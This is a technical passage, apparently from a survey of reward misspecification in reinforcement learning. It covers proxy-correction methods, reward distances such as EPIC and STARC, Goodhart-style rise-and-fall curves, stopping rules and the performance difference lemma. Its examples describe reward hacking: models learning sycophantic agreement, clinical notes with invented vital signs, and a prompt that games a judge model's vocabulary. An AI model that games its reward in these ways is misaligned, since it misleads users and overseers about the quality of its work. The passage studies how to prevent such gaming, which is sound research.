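| PPO (standard) | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The scores are improvements over the initial model, averaged over five runs. Each is the peak of a curve that later declines, so reaching it in practice requires knowing when to stop. The poor result for worst-case value is weak evidence about pessimism based on coverage, because the version they tested allows the same total error for every prompt, regardless of which responses the reward model saw in training.

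### Repairing the proxy

Penalties limit the damage from a faulty proxy but don't correct it. Wang and colleagues object that penalties also suppress useful improvements and "hide the deeper question of what objective should be optimized". If the best behavior is far from the data, a strong penalty keeps the policy from reaching it, while weakening the penalty exposes the policy to the proxy's errors.

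A penalty toward a fixed model can fall short even when the reward is correct. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a task where the starting model needs at most six tries on average to produce an optimal response. Policy-gradient training then makes that response exponentially rare for a long time, even as the average reward rises, at any strength of KL penalty. The $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{opt}}$ term in the regret bound therefore stays large. They address this by replacing the reference with the current policy at regular intervals. With a faulty proxy, however, this would let the policy move further from the training distribution. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a response can become up to $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely in each round, and up to $e^{10/\beta}$ times as likely after ten rounds.

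The alternative is to correct the proxy where the policy is going to use it. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs experts should label, if they can label only a few before training. Suppose the labels come from outputs drawn from a distribution $\rho$, and the designer uses them to correct the proxy to $\hat R$. Training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ then has a regret, measured on the penalized true reward, of at most

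$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\;C_\rho\;\mathrm{Var}_\rho(R-\hat R).$$

The variance is the error that remains after correction. $C_\rho$ is the largest ratio between the probability of an output under any policy that training might produce and its probability under $\rho$. The designer can choose $\rho$, and $C_\rho$ is smallest when $\rho$ gives each output a probability proportional to the highest probability that any of those policies gives it. This distribution is called the envelope. The same construction gave the smallest possible ratio for all policies in the definition of coverability.

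Computing the envelope requires assuming that training finds the exact optimum of the penalized reward, and that both the true reward and the corrected proxy lie within a set distance of the original proxy. One can then sample from the envelope fairly easily by training a model on the original proxy, drawing outputs from it, and keeping each one with a probability that is higher for rarer outputs. This finds the proxy's mistakes because a model trained on the proxy often produces outputs that the proxy overrates. In a simplified setting with $K$ overrated outputs that together have probability $\epsilon$ under the starting model, sampling from the envelope finds them all with on the order of $K\log K$ labels. Labeling the starting model's own outputs takes about $1/\epsilon$ times as many.

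In an experiment close to this setting, Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer, and the proxy rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time at first, and optimizing the proxy would raise this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the model's own answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because nearly all of those answers were correct. With 256 labels from the envelope, the error rate was 2.1%.

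In the other experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the proxy was a model that graded the notes for completeness. The grader gave credit for recorded vital signs, so it overrated notes that made them up. Its instructions were rewritten based on eight labeled notes. When those eight came from the starting model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% before training to 19.8% after. When they came from the envelope, the share after training was 1.0%. A stronger language model, rather than physicians, judged quality. It gave the trained model 0.563 with labels from the starting model and 0.658 with labels from the envelope. The score before this training was 0.651, so the envelope labels prevented harm but hardly improved the notes.

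Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that a designer usually can't verify the assumption that the proxy is close to the truth. The assumption also determines which errors the method can find. A model trained on the proxy often produces outputs that the proxy overrates and rarely produces ones that it underrates. If $S$ is the assumed limit on how much the proxy can misjudge one output relative to another, the envelope makes an output at most $e^{S/\beta}$ times as likely as that model does. A good response that the proxy badly underrates may therefore never be labeled.

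## Distances between reward functions and the limits of optimizing a proxy

To assume that a proxy is close to the true reward, we need a measure of closeness. The size of the error is a poor measure because positive rescaling and potential shaping can change it without changing which policy is best. Several researchers have therefore defined distances that ignore both. Computing such a distance requires the true reward or a trusted stand-in, so these distances are mainly useful in benchmarks. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that researchers can use them there to rate a learned reward without training a policy on it.

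### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first of these distances, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Rewards may now depend on the next state as well, so we write $R(s,a,s')$. EPIC first replaces each reward by a canonically shaped version:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random states and $A$ is a random action, all drawn independently, for example uniformly. Shaping drops out because adding $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to $R$ produces changes in the four terms that sum to zero. If $m$ is the average potential, these changes are $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, $\gamma^2m-\gamma\Phi(s')$, $\Phi(s)-\gamma m$ and $\gamma m-\gamma^2m$.

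The second step is to compute the Pearson correlation $r$ between the two canonical rewards over a coverage distribution $\mathcal D$ of transitions and convert it to the Pearson distance $D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}=\sqrt{(1-r)/2}$. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Positive rescaling doesn't change the correlation, so two rewards that differ only by scale and shaping have distance 0.

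Gleave and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for the proxy has regret of at most

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)\ \le\ \frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R,\hat R).$$

$\|R\|_2$ is the root-mean-square true reward under $\mathcal D$. $K$ is a coverage ratio for single time steps. At every step, the optimal policies for the proxy and true rewards each make any given transition with at most $K$ times its probability under $\mathcal D$.

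The factor of 16 is $2 \times 2 \times 4$. Dividing each canonical reward by its root-mean-square size gives two rewards that differ by $2D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}$ in root mean square. As in the earlier bounds, the regret bound counts this difference once under each of the two policies, and each change of distribution multiplies it by $K$, which gives $4KD_{\mathrm{EPIC}}/(1-\gamma)$. Undoing the division multiplies the bound by the size of the canonical true reward, which is at most $4\|R\|_2$ because the canonical form has four terms.

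With uniform coverage, $K$ is at most $|S|^2|A|$, the number of conceivable transitions, which makes the bound very loose. For a reward that depends only on the current state, the canonical form is $\gamma$ times the amount by which the next state's reward exceeds the average. The distance in the A/B example therefore depends only on the correlation between the true state rewards $(0, 0.5, 0)$ and the proxy's $(0, 0.5, 1)$. This correlation is zero, so the distance is 0.71. If there are two actions in each state, $K$ can be as large as 18, and the bound is about 5,900, although no policy can lose more than 49.5.

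### Transitions that never happen

EPIC's canonical form pairs states at random, so it uses rewards for transitions that the environment doesn't allow, as Gleave and colleagues intended. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. A policy trained on it still goes to A, so its behavior doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C instead of B. Computing EPIC doesn't require knowledge of the dynamics, so the distance can reflect errors that would matter only in a different environment.

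The same feature is a weakness for learned rewards. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. No training data contain such a transition, so its learned reward is arbitrary, but EPIC still includes that reward in its averages. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of the environment. In the formula above, $S'$ becomes a successor of $s$. The first and last terms of the expectation become $\gamma R(s',A,S'')$ and $-\gamma R(S',A,S'')$, where $S''$ is a successor of $s'$. The last term can still pair states that no action connects, but they are usually near each other. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and a robot arm, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies better than EPIC did.

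Missing data cause a related problem. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, while an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. If rewards are known only for observed transitions, EPIC's averages omit most of their terms and the shaping no longer cancels. They found DARD sensitive to the same gaps. Their own distance adds further averages over the sampled transitions to reduce the leftover shaping. They tested it in seven domains, including gridworlds, StarCraft II and hospital records, partly by checking whether rewards inferred from the same agent were closer together than rewards inferred from different agents.

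### STARC

Skalse and colleagues use the dynamics from the start. Their family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), has three steps.

Computing a STARC distance between two rewards takes three steps. First, a linear map canonicalizes each reward. It removes potential shaping and any redistribution of reward among next states that leaves the average for each state and action unchanged. Second, each canonical reward, unless it is zero, is divided by its norm to remove the scale. Third, an ordinary distance, such as the Euclidean one, is computed between the results. Two rewards have STARC distance zero exactly when they rank all policies in the same order.

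One way to canonicalize, called value-adjusted levelling (VAL), fixes any policy $\pi$ and computes

$$c(R)(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V^\pi(s')\big]-V^\pi(s).$$

This is $Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, the advantage of an action over the policy's average behavior in that state. Under the true reward in the A/B example, if $\pi$ chooses at random, action $a$ has an advantage of 24.75 and action $b$ has an advantage of −24.75. A proxy reward of 1 in B swaps these two values. The choice of action makes no difference in any other state, so the canonical rewards are negatives of each other, and after normalization their Euclidean distance is 2, the largest possible.

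The next table again varies the proxy's reward in B. EPIC uses uniform distributions, and the policy trained on the proxy is optimal for the proxy.

| Proxy reward in B | EPIC distance | STARC distance (VAL) | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.51 | 2 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 2 | 49.5 |

The STARC distance jumps where the regret jumps. At exactly 0.5, both choices have the same proxy return and the canonical proxy is zero. Just above or below 0.5, the advantages are tiny, but normalization rescales them to unit length. This rescaling also magnifies the noise in advantages estimated from samples.

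### Upper and lower bounds on regret

Skalse and colleagues define two properties, soundness and completeness, that a distance $d$ between reward functions should have. An optimizer of the proxy could move from a policy $\pi_1$ to any policy $\pi_2$ whose proxy return is at least as high, which would lose $J_R(\pi_1)-J_R(\pi_2)$ in true return. $W$ is the largest such loss over all such pairs of policies, divided by the difference between the best and worst achievable true returns. The distance is sound if $W\le U\,d$ for some constant $U$, so that a small distance guarantees a small worst-case loss. It is complete if $W\ge L\,d$ for some positive constant $L$, so that the worst-case loss can be small only if the distance is small. The constants may depend on the environment but not on the two rewards.

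The geometry of occupancy measures shows why STARC distances have both properties. The feasible occupancy measures form a polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies, and the polytope lies in a flat subspace of dimension $|S|(|A|-1)$. Within this subspace, the return is linear and increases fastest in the direction of the reward's projection onto the subspace. The projection removes shaping, so the projections of two rewards differ only in scale and in the angle $\theta$ between them. Every STARC distance equals this angle up to constant factors.

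Now move from one occupancy measure to another without lowering the proxy return. For $\theta$ up to 90°, the true return falls by at most $\|R\|\sin\theta$ per unit of distance, where $\|R\|$ is the length of the projected true reward. The worst direction is perpendicular to the proxy. If the polytope has diameter $\ell$, the total loss is at most $\ell\,\|R\|\sin\theta$. If all states are reachable, the polytope also contains a ball of some diameter $b$, so there is room for a move of length $b$ in the worst direction, with a loss of $b\,\|R\|\sin\theta$. The achievable range lies between $b\|R\|$ and $\ell\|R\|$ for the same reasons. Dividing gives

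$$\frac{b}{\ell}\,\sin\theta\ \le\ W\ \le\ \frac{\ell}{b}\,\sin\theta .$$

For larger angles, $W$ is at least $b/\ell$. Any distance $d'$ that is sound and complete also stays within constant factors of $W$, and therefore of $\theta$. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve substantially on STARC. However, these factors are constant only in the sense that they don't depend on the rewards. If some choices barely affect where the policy spends its time, the polytope is thin, $\ell/b$ is very large, and the two bounds are far apart.

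### The dispute over EPIC

EPIC has a regret bound, but Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC isn't sound. These results are compatible because soundness is defined by the loss relative to the range of achievable returns, while EPIC's bound scales with $\|R\|_2$, which can be very large even when that range is small.

In the A/B example, suppose both rewards also give 1,000 for jumping from A to B, which never happens. This shared term dominates the correlation, and the EPIC distance falls from 0.71 to about 0.0008. The proxy's optimal policy still loses all the true reward, although a designer who looked only at the distance would think the proxy nearly perfect. EPIC's bound remains valid, at about 7,900, because $\|R\|_2$ has grown to 333. The STARC distance stays at 2 because VAL averages only over next states that can occur.

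EPIC isn't complete either, because the EPIC distance can be positive between two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions, even though every policy has the same return under both. DARD has the same fault. Skalse and colleagues construct a cycle of three states in which every action leads to the next state. Two rewards that are zero on all possible transitions but differ on the impossible ones have a positive DARD distance. Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound for DARD.

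A STARC distance, however, holds only for one set of dynamics. Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as a serious limitation, because VAL needs only samples from the environment, and someone who plans to use the reward elsewhere can sample from the new environment instead. This works if the designer knows where the policy will run, which EPIC doesn't require. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that people compare rewards directly to avoid training policies, and estimating $V^\pi$ can take about as much computation as training one.

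Estimates of these distances can also be inaccurate. Skalse and colleagues estimated VAL distances in Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm with continuous states. They got 0.90 for the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, where the correct value is 0, and 1.71 for the distance between the true reward and its negative, where the correct value is 2. The estimates ranked the five rewards in the test correctly, but they would be poor inputs to a regret bound.

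### Tests of the distances

In small environments, where exact computation is possible, STARC correlated better with the regret of optimal policies than its predecessors did. Skalse and colleagues tested this on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated decision processes with 32 states, 4 actions and $\gamma=0.95$.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
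| STARC (VAL, Euclidean norm) | 0.856 |
| STARC (VAL, sum of absolute values) | 0.873 |

EPIC explains 61% of the variance, and the Euclidean VAL distance explains 73%. The experiment covered 223 combinations of canonicalization, normalization and distance. VAL beat EPIC's canonical form in 40 of the 42 settings where both used the same normalization and distance. Normalization and distance also mattered, since EPIC's canonical form had a correlation of only 0.052 with maximum norms. The experiment used random transitions and random rewards, which are very different from the environments in which designers work, where proxies usually resemble the true reward.

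More recent tests apply EPIC to rewards that people or models produced, with mixed results. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the EPIC distance between the ground-truth reward and reward models that judge images. Fine-tuning lowered this distance substantially in every environment, and policies trained on the fine-tuned models came much closer to those trained on the true reward.

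*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) found that rewards written by a language model did not generally produce better policies when they were closer to the benchmark's own reward. In the methods it covers, the language model writes reward code, trains policies on it and revises the code after seeing the results. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards from four methods had average EPIC distances of about 0.2 to 0.3 from the benchmark's reward, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Among the rewards from these methods, the rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on the arm tasks and +0.08 on four simulated locomotion and reaching tasks, though it reached 0.4 in either direction on single tasks. Revising the code improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the benchmark's.

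This doesn't contradict EPIC's theorem, which gives only an upper bound and applies to optimal policies. The training runs were short, so a reward that was easy to learn from could produce better results than one closer to the reference. The coverage distribution came from a competent policy and may have missed states that weaker policies visit often. The scores also measured task success or physical quantities such as distance traveled, rather than return under the reference reward.

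The reference reward can itself be wrong. In the same work, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Measuring another reward function's distance from that reference would not have revealed the problem.

### Why true return can rise and then fall

So far we have compared rewards through the final policies they produce. In 2023, Karwowski and colleagues used the polytope to study what happens during training and explain Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning. They model training as steepest ascent, which always moves the occupancy measure in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest.

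In one example, a single state has three actions: a useful answer, a flattering answer and gibberish. Their true rewards are 1, 0.2 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 0.9, 1 and 0. The polytope is a triangle of action probabilities, and the angle between the projected rewards is 54°. Training starts in the middle of the triangle.

| Point on the path | Useful | Flattering | Gibberish | Proxy return | True return |
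|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Edge of the triangle | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| End | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

At first, training moves probability from gibberish to both useful and flattering answers. In the interior of the polytope, the path runs parallel to the projected proxy, so the true return rises as long as the angle is below 90°. Once the probability of gibberish reaches zero, the path can't continue in that direction. Training can then raise the proxy only by moving along the edge from useful answers to flattering ones, which lowers the true return.

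A larger polytope has many faces, and the path turns at each one. After a turn, the true return may keep rising or begin to fall. The gain in proxy return per unit of distance never increases along the path, so later segments point further away from the proxy's direction. A fall therefore becomes more likely the longer training continues, though it is less likely when the angle between the rewards is smaller. In the A/B example, the projected rewards point in opposite directions, so the true return falls from the first step.

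### When to stop

A designer who knows that the angle is at most $\theta$ can stop before any harm is possible. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, for a step from policy $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$, some true reward within that angle falls exactly when

$$\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{\hat R}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta^{\pi_{i+1}}-\eta^{\pi_i}\|}\ <\ \sin\theta\;\|\hat R\|,$$

where $\eta^\pi=d^\pi/(1-\gamma)$ and $\|\hat R\|$ is the length of the projected proxy. The left side equals $\|\hat R\|\cos\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the angle between the step and the proxy. A true reward can lie up to $\theta$ further away, on the far side of the proxy. Its angle to the step is then $\varphi+\theta$, which exceeds 90° exactly when $\cos\varphi<\sin\theta$. The rule is to stop at the first step that meets the condition. If the gain per unit of distance never increases, this point also has the best worst-case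 true return on the path.

In the triangle, $\|\hat R\|$ is 0.78 and the threshold for 54° is 0.63. Proxy return rises by 0.78 per unit of distance on the first leg and by 0.07 on the second, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true return is highest. But if the designer wrongly believes that the angle is at most 5°, the threshold falls just below 0.07, and training continues along the second leg to the flattering answer.

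Stopping early can also lose true reward. Suppose the true rewards are 0.2 for the useful answer, 1 for the flattering one and 0 for gibberish. The angle to the proxy is 44°, within the designer's limit of 54°, and the rule stops at the same place. The true return there is 0.62, whereas full optimization would have reached 1. Because the rule protects against every reward function within the angle, it gives up improvement under most of them.

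Karwowski and colleagues show that, for rewards of length 1, the regret at the stopping point is at most the polytope's diameter minus the product of the distance traveled and $\cos\theta$. In the first version of the triangle, this bound is 0.88 and the actual regret is 0.42.

### The 2023 experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the explanation in gridworlds, cliff-walking tasks, random decision processes and trees. They built proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in ten proportions, then trained on these proxies while gradually reducing an entropy bonus or a similar source of randomness. In 19.3% of 30,400 runs, the final true return was below its earlier peak. This percentage depends on how they sampled the rewards, and it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

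With the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it also gave up a considerable amount of true reward. The table shows how much true reward was lost by stopping rather than optimizing the proxy to the end, for the runs with an entropy bonus. A negative loss means that stopping helped.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random decision processes | 10% | 0.1% | −43% |
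| Trees | 20% | 10% | −49% |
| Gridworld | 29% | 21% | −21% |
| Gridworld with a safe path | 41% | 36% | −62% |
| Cliff | 44% | 44% | −14% |

Across all runs the average loss was about 26%. Most runs had no fall to prevent, so stopping usually reduced the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule mainly for cases where avoiding a fall is essential. The rule also requires an estimate of the occupancy measure and an upper limit on the angle, and checking that limit requires access to the true reward.

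### From angles to correlations

The stopping rule selects a point on one training path. Karwowski and colleagues also derive an objective for choosing among all policies by their worst-case true return. This objective is the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to $\tan\theta$ and to the size of the occupancy measure's component perpendicular to the proxy.

In their 2026 work on correlated proxies, Liu and colleagues arrive at nearly the same objective from data. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they assume a correlation $r$ on a reference policy's behavior. If the new policy visits only pairs that the reference policy also visits, with a proxy gain of $G$ standard deviations and an occupancy divergence of $\chi^2$, then

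$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ r\,G-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-G^2}.$$

The correlation $r$ is the cosine of an angle $\theta$, measured with the reference policy's visits as weights. $\chi^2$ is the squared length of the change in occupancy, $G$ is the component of that change along the proxy, and the last square root is the component perpendicular to the proxy. Dividing by $r$ gives the penalty a factor of $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, which is $\tan\theta$ again.

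This improves on the earlier bound by Laidlaw and colleagues, which also penalizes the part along the proxy. With $r=0.9$, $G=1$ and $\chi^2=1$, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.63 to 0.9. At $\chi^2=4$, the guaranteed gain is only about 0.14 under both bounds. In experiments in five environments, Liu and colleagues obtained better worst-case returns than those from the occupancy penalty. The correlation is easier to estimate than an angle in the full polytope because it requires true-reward labels only on the reference policy's behavior.

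### Other shapes of the curve

A rise followed by a fall is only one way true reward can change as a proxy is optimized. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies methods in which a single setting controls how strongly the proxy influences the output, such as the number of responses from which a reward model picks the best. Under regularity conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as this setting increases, so it can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. True reward can change direction more than once along a path across a polytope with many faces, because a decline can begin or end wherever the path turns.

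Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, adds that the distance from the starting policy doesn't determine how vulnerable a method is. A small policy change can exploit a large error in the proxy, as in the heavy-tail example, while a large change may go in directions where the proxy is accurate. In one production system, a revised prompt raised a judge model's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely by adopting vocabulary that the judge tended to accept. The system's precision at its actual task, identifying defects, did not change.

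## The performance difference lemma and new starting states

So far, every comparison of returns has assumed a single distribution of starting states, but that distribution often changes after training. A delivery robot may start nearly all of its training runs at the depot and, once deployed, start half of its runs wherever the last delivery ended. If the policy stays fixed, its regret under the old starting distribution bounds its regret under the new one. To derive this bound, we need an identity that splits the difference between two policies' returns into contributions from individual decisions.

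### The lemma

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved the identity, now known as the performance difference lemma. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

$$J(\pi')-J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^{\pi'}}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Returns and values in this section use the true reward unless the text mentions a proxy. As in VAL, the advantage $A^\pi$ is $Q^\pi-V^\pi$. The lemma averages $A^\pi$ over the states and actions that occur under $\pi'$, not $\pi$.

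The proof is short because we have already done most of the work for potential shaping. Written out, the advantage is

$$A^\pi(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s),$$

which is the true reward plus a shaping term with potential $\Phi=V^\pi$. Shaping lowers every policy's return by the average potential of the starting state, and here that average is $J(\pi)$. If we treat $A^\pi$ as a reward function, the return of $\pi'$ is therefore $J(\pi')-J(\pi)$. It is also the effective horizon times the average of $A^\pi$ under $d^{\pi'}$, as for any reward. Setting the two expressions equal gives the lemma. Kakade and Langford's own proof adds and subtracts $V^\pi(s_t)$ at every step of a run, and the same terms cancel.

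In the A/B example, let $\pi$ be $\pi_B$ and $\pi'$ be $\pi_A$. Choosing $a$ in the start state has an advantage of 49.5 over $\pi_B$, and the choice of action makes no difference in any other state. Since $\pi_A$ spends 0.01 of its discounted time in the start state, the lemma gives $100\times 0.01\times 49.5=49.5$, the correct difference.

### Regret, decision by decision

Now compare the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with an optimal policy $\pi^*$, whose values we write as $V^*$ and $Q^*$. Let $Q^*(s,\hat\pi)=\sum_a\hat\pi(a\mid s)\,Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of letting $\hat\pi$ make one decision in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The lemma then gives

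$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\hat\pi}}\big[g(s)\big],\qquad g(s)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,\hat\pi).$$

The gap $g(s)$ is the value lost through a single decision by $\hat\pi$ in state $s$. It can't be negative, because $V^*(s)$ is the value of the best action in $s$. Regret is the expected discounted sum of these losses over the states that $\hat\pi$ itself visits during a run.

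This accounting attributes the loss to different states than the reward-error decomposition does. In the A/B example, that decomposition attributes the regret of $\pi_B$ to the 99% of its time spent in B, where the proxy is wrong. Under this accounting, the gap in B is zero because no choices remain there, so all of the regret comes from the one choice in the start state.

We could also use the lemma to average the advantages of $\pi^*$ over $\hat\pi$ at the states that $\pi^*$ visits. The total is the same, but some of the terms may be negative. Suppose the best route crosses a narrow bridge, and $\hat\pi$ avoids the bridge but would fall off if it started there. Stepping onto the bridge and then following $\hat\pi$ is worse than walking around, so the first step of the optimal route has a negative advantage. The later steps across the bridge have positive advantages that make up for it.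 Gaps are never negative, so they can't cancel in this way, and the next bound depends on that.

### Changing where runs begin

Let $\mu_0$ be the distribution of starting states in training and $\rho$ the distribution in deployment. The policy, the dynamics, the true reward and the discount factor all stay the same. Write $d_{\mu_0}^{\hat\pi}(s)$ and $d_\rho^{\hat\pi}(s)$ for the shares of time that $\hat\pi$ spends in state $s$ from the two sets of starts. Multiplying and dividing by the training share gives

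$$\mathrm{Reg}_\rho(\hat\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s\frac{d_\rho^{\hat\pi}(s)}{d_{\mu_0}^{\hat\pi}(s)}\,d_{\mu_0}^{\hat\pi}(s)\,g(s)\ \le\ \Big(\max_s\frac{d_\rho^{\hat\pi}(s)}{d_{\mu_0}^{\hat\pi}(s)}\Big)\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mu_0}(\hat\pi).$$

The proof uses two facts. First, the gap function is the same in training and deployment, because $V^*$ and $Q^*$ don't depend on where runs begin. (Every finite decision process has a single policy that is optimal from every starting state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) credits this result to Bellman and Dreyfus.) Second, no gap is negative, so replacing each ratio with the largest one can't decrease the sum.

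This bound contains no ratio for the optimal policy, unlike the coverage bound for reward error, and it adds no factor of the horizon. A designer with a simulator can estimate the ratio for $\hat\pi$ by running that policy from both sets of starts, without knowing the true reward. Training regret is harder to measure because it requires the true reward and the best achievable return.

A cruder bound uses only the starting-state probabilities. The regret from $\rho$ is an average of nonnegative regrets from single starting states, so it is at most $\max_s\rho(s)/\mu_0(s)$ times the training regret. The ratio of visits is never larger than this and may be much smaller. Suppose every training run of the delivery robot begins at the depot and passes a certain corner exactly ten steps later, and every deployment run begins at that corner. The ratio of starting probabilities is infinite. But every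 state from the corner onwards gets at most $0.99^{-10}\approx 1.11$ times its share of the time in training, so deployment regret is at most 11% higher than training regret.

### A ratio of 5,000

The ratio is large when deployment often begins in situations that training hardly ever included. Suppose a policy follows a proxy goal that agrees with the true goal in ordinary situations. In a few situations the two goals conflict, and following the proxy then costs 100, the whole return of a run that could have earned 1 per step at $\gamma=0.99$. These situations make up 0.0001 of training starts and 0.5 of deployment starts, and runs from the two kinds of start have no states in common. Then

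$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mu_0}=0.0001\times 100=0.01,\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_\rho=0.5\times 100=50.$$

Regret rises by a factor of exactly 5,000, the largest ratio ($0.5/0.0001$). The bound is exact here because all of the regret occurs where the ratio is largest.

The training regret of 0.01 is 0.01% of the available return, and most designers would consider the policy finished. Testing it on training situations wouldn't help much, since 1,000 random runs have a 90% chance of including no conflict. To guarantee deployment regret below 1, the designer would need training regret below 0.0002.

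The bound becomes much looser if the policy also loses a little reward in ordinary situations. If it loses 1 in each, training regret is about 1.01 and deployment regret is 50.5, but the bound is about 5,050, even though no policy can lose more than 100. The bound multiplies all of the training regret by 5,000, including the part from ordinary situations, which are less common in deployment than in training. A designer who can tell the two kinds of situation apart can apply a separate ratio to each and recover the deployment regret of 50.5, but identifying the rare kind is usually the hard part.

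### The mismatch coefficient in policy gradient theory

A similar ratio limits what policy gradient methods can achieve in training. A policy visits nearly the same states after a small change, so by the lemma, the gain from that change depends on the average advantage at the states that the current policy $\pi$ visits. But the distance to the optimum depends on the average advantage at the states that $\pi^*$ visits. Kakade and Langford call this difference between the two sets of states a "measure mismatch". Because of it, a policy may have almost nothing to gain from small changes and still be far from optimal.

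They limit the damage as follows. Suppose that at the states $\pi$ visits from $\mu_0$, no other policy has an average advantage over $\pi$ of more than $\varepsilon$. Then the regret of $\pi$ from any starting distribution $\rho$ is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\max_s\frac{d_\rho^{\pi^*}(s)}{d_{\mu_0}^{\pi}(s)}\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d_\rho^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu_0(s)}.$$

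We get the first inequality by applying the same multiplication and division as before to the advantage of the best action in each state, which is never negative. The second holds because the first step of a run has weight $1-\gamma$, so $d_{\mu_0}^\pi(s)$ is at least $(1-\gamma)\mu_0(s)$.

Agarwal and colleagues call the last ratio, $\max_s d_\rho^{\pi^*}(s)/\mu_0(s)$, the distribution mismatch coefficient. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, notes that for a uniform $\mu_0$ it is at most the number of states. (The term has another use. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, mean the error from sampling all time steps equally when the gradient formula discounts later ones.)

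The coefficient compares the optimal policy's visits with the training starts, whereas the transfer bound compares one policy's visits from two sets of starts. The transfer bound uses a known training regret to bound the regret from new starts. The policy gradient bound assumes only that training has stalled, so its proof must also show that the policy is good at all. It therefore depends on states that an unknown optimal policy visits, and its second form has an extra horizon factor.

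For the simplest policy gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities directly, Agarwal and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of gradient steps needed. The bound grows with the square of the coefficient, so raising the coefficient from 1 to 5,000 multiplies it by 25 million. They also prove that some condition of this kind is necessary. In their example, a chain of states has a reward only at the far end, and the policy chooses the one useful action with a probability below 1/4 in every state. If the chain has 1,000 steps, the gradient is smaller than $10^{-119}$, yet the policy falls short of the optimum by at least 125. Natural policy gradient rescales each update so that rarely visited states count as much as common ones. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the coefficient if every state has its own parameters and the gradients are exact. With sampled gradients or a restricted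 class of policies, the problem partly returns.

Training can also create the mismatch. Kakade and Langford describe a two-state process where the policy initially spends 20% of its time in the second state. As it learns to collect a modest reward in the first state, its share of time in the second falls to about $10^{-7}$, and learning there nearly stops. They recommend starting training runs from a more uniform distribution than the one the designer cares about, or from states that an optimal policy is likely to visit. For a policy that will later face new starting states, this also lowers the ratio in the transfer bound.

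### When the dynamics change

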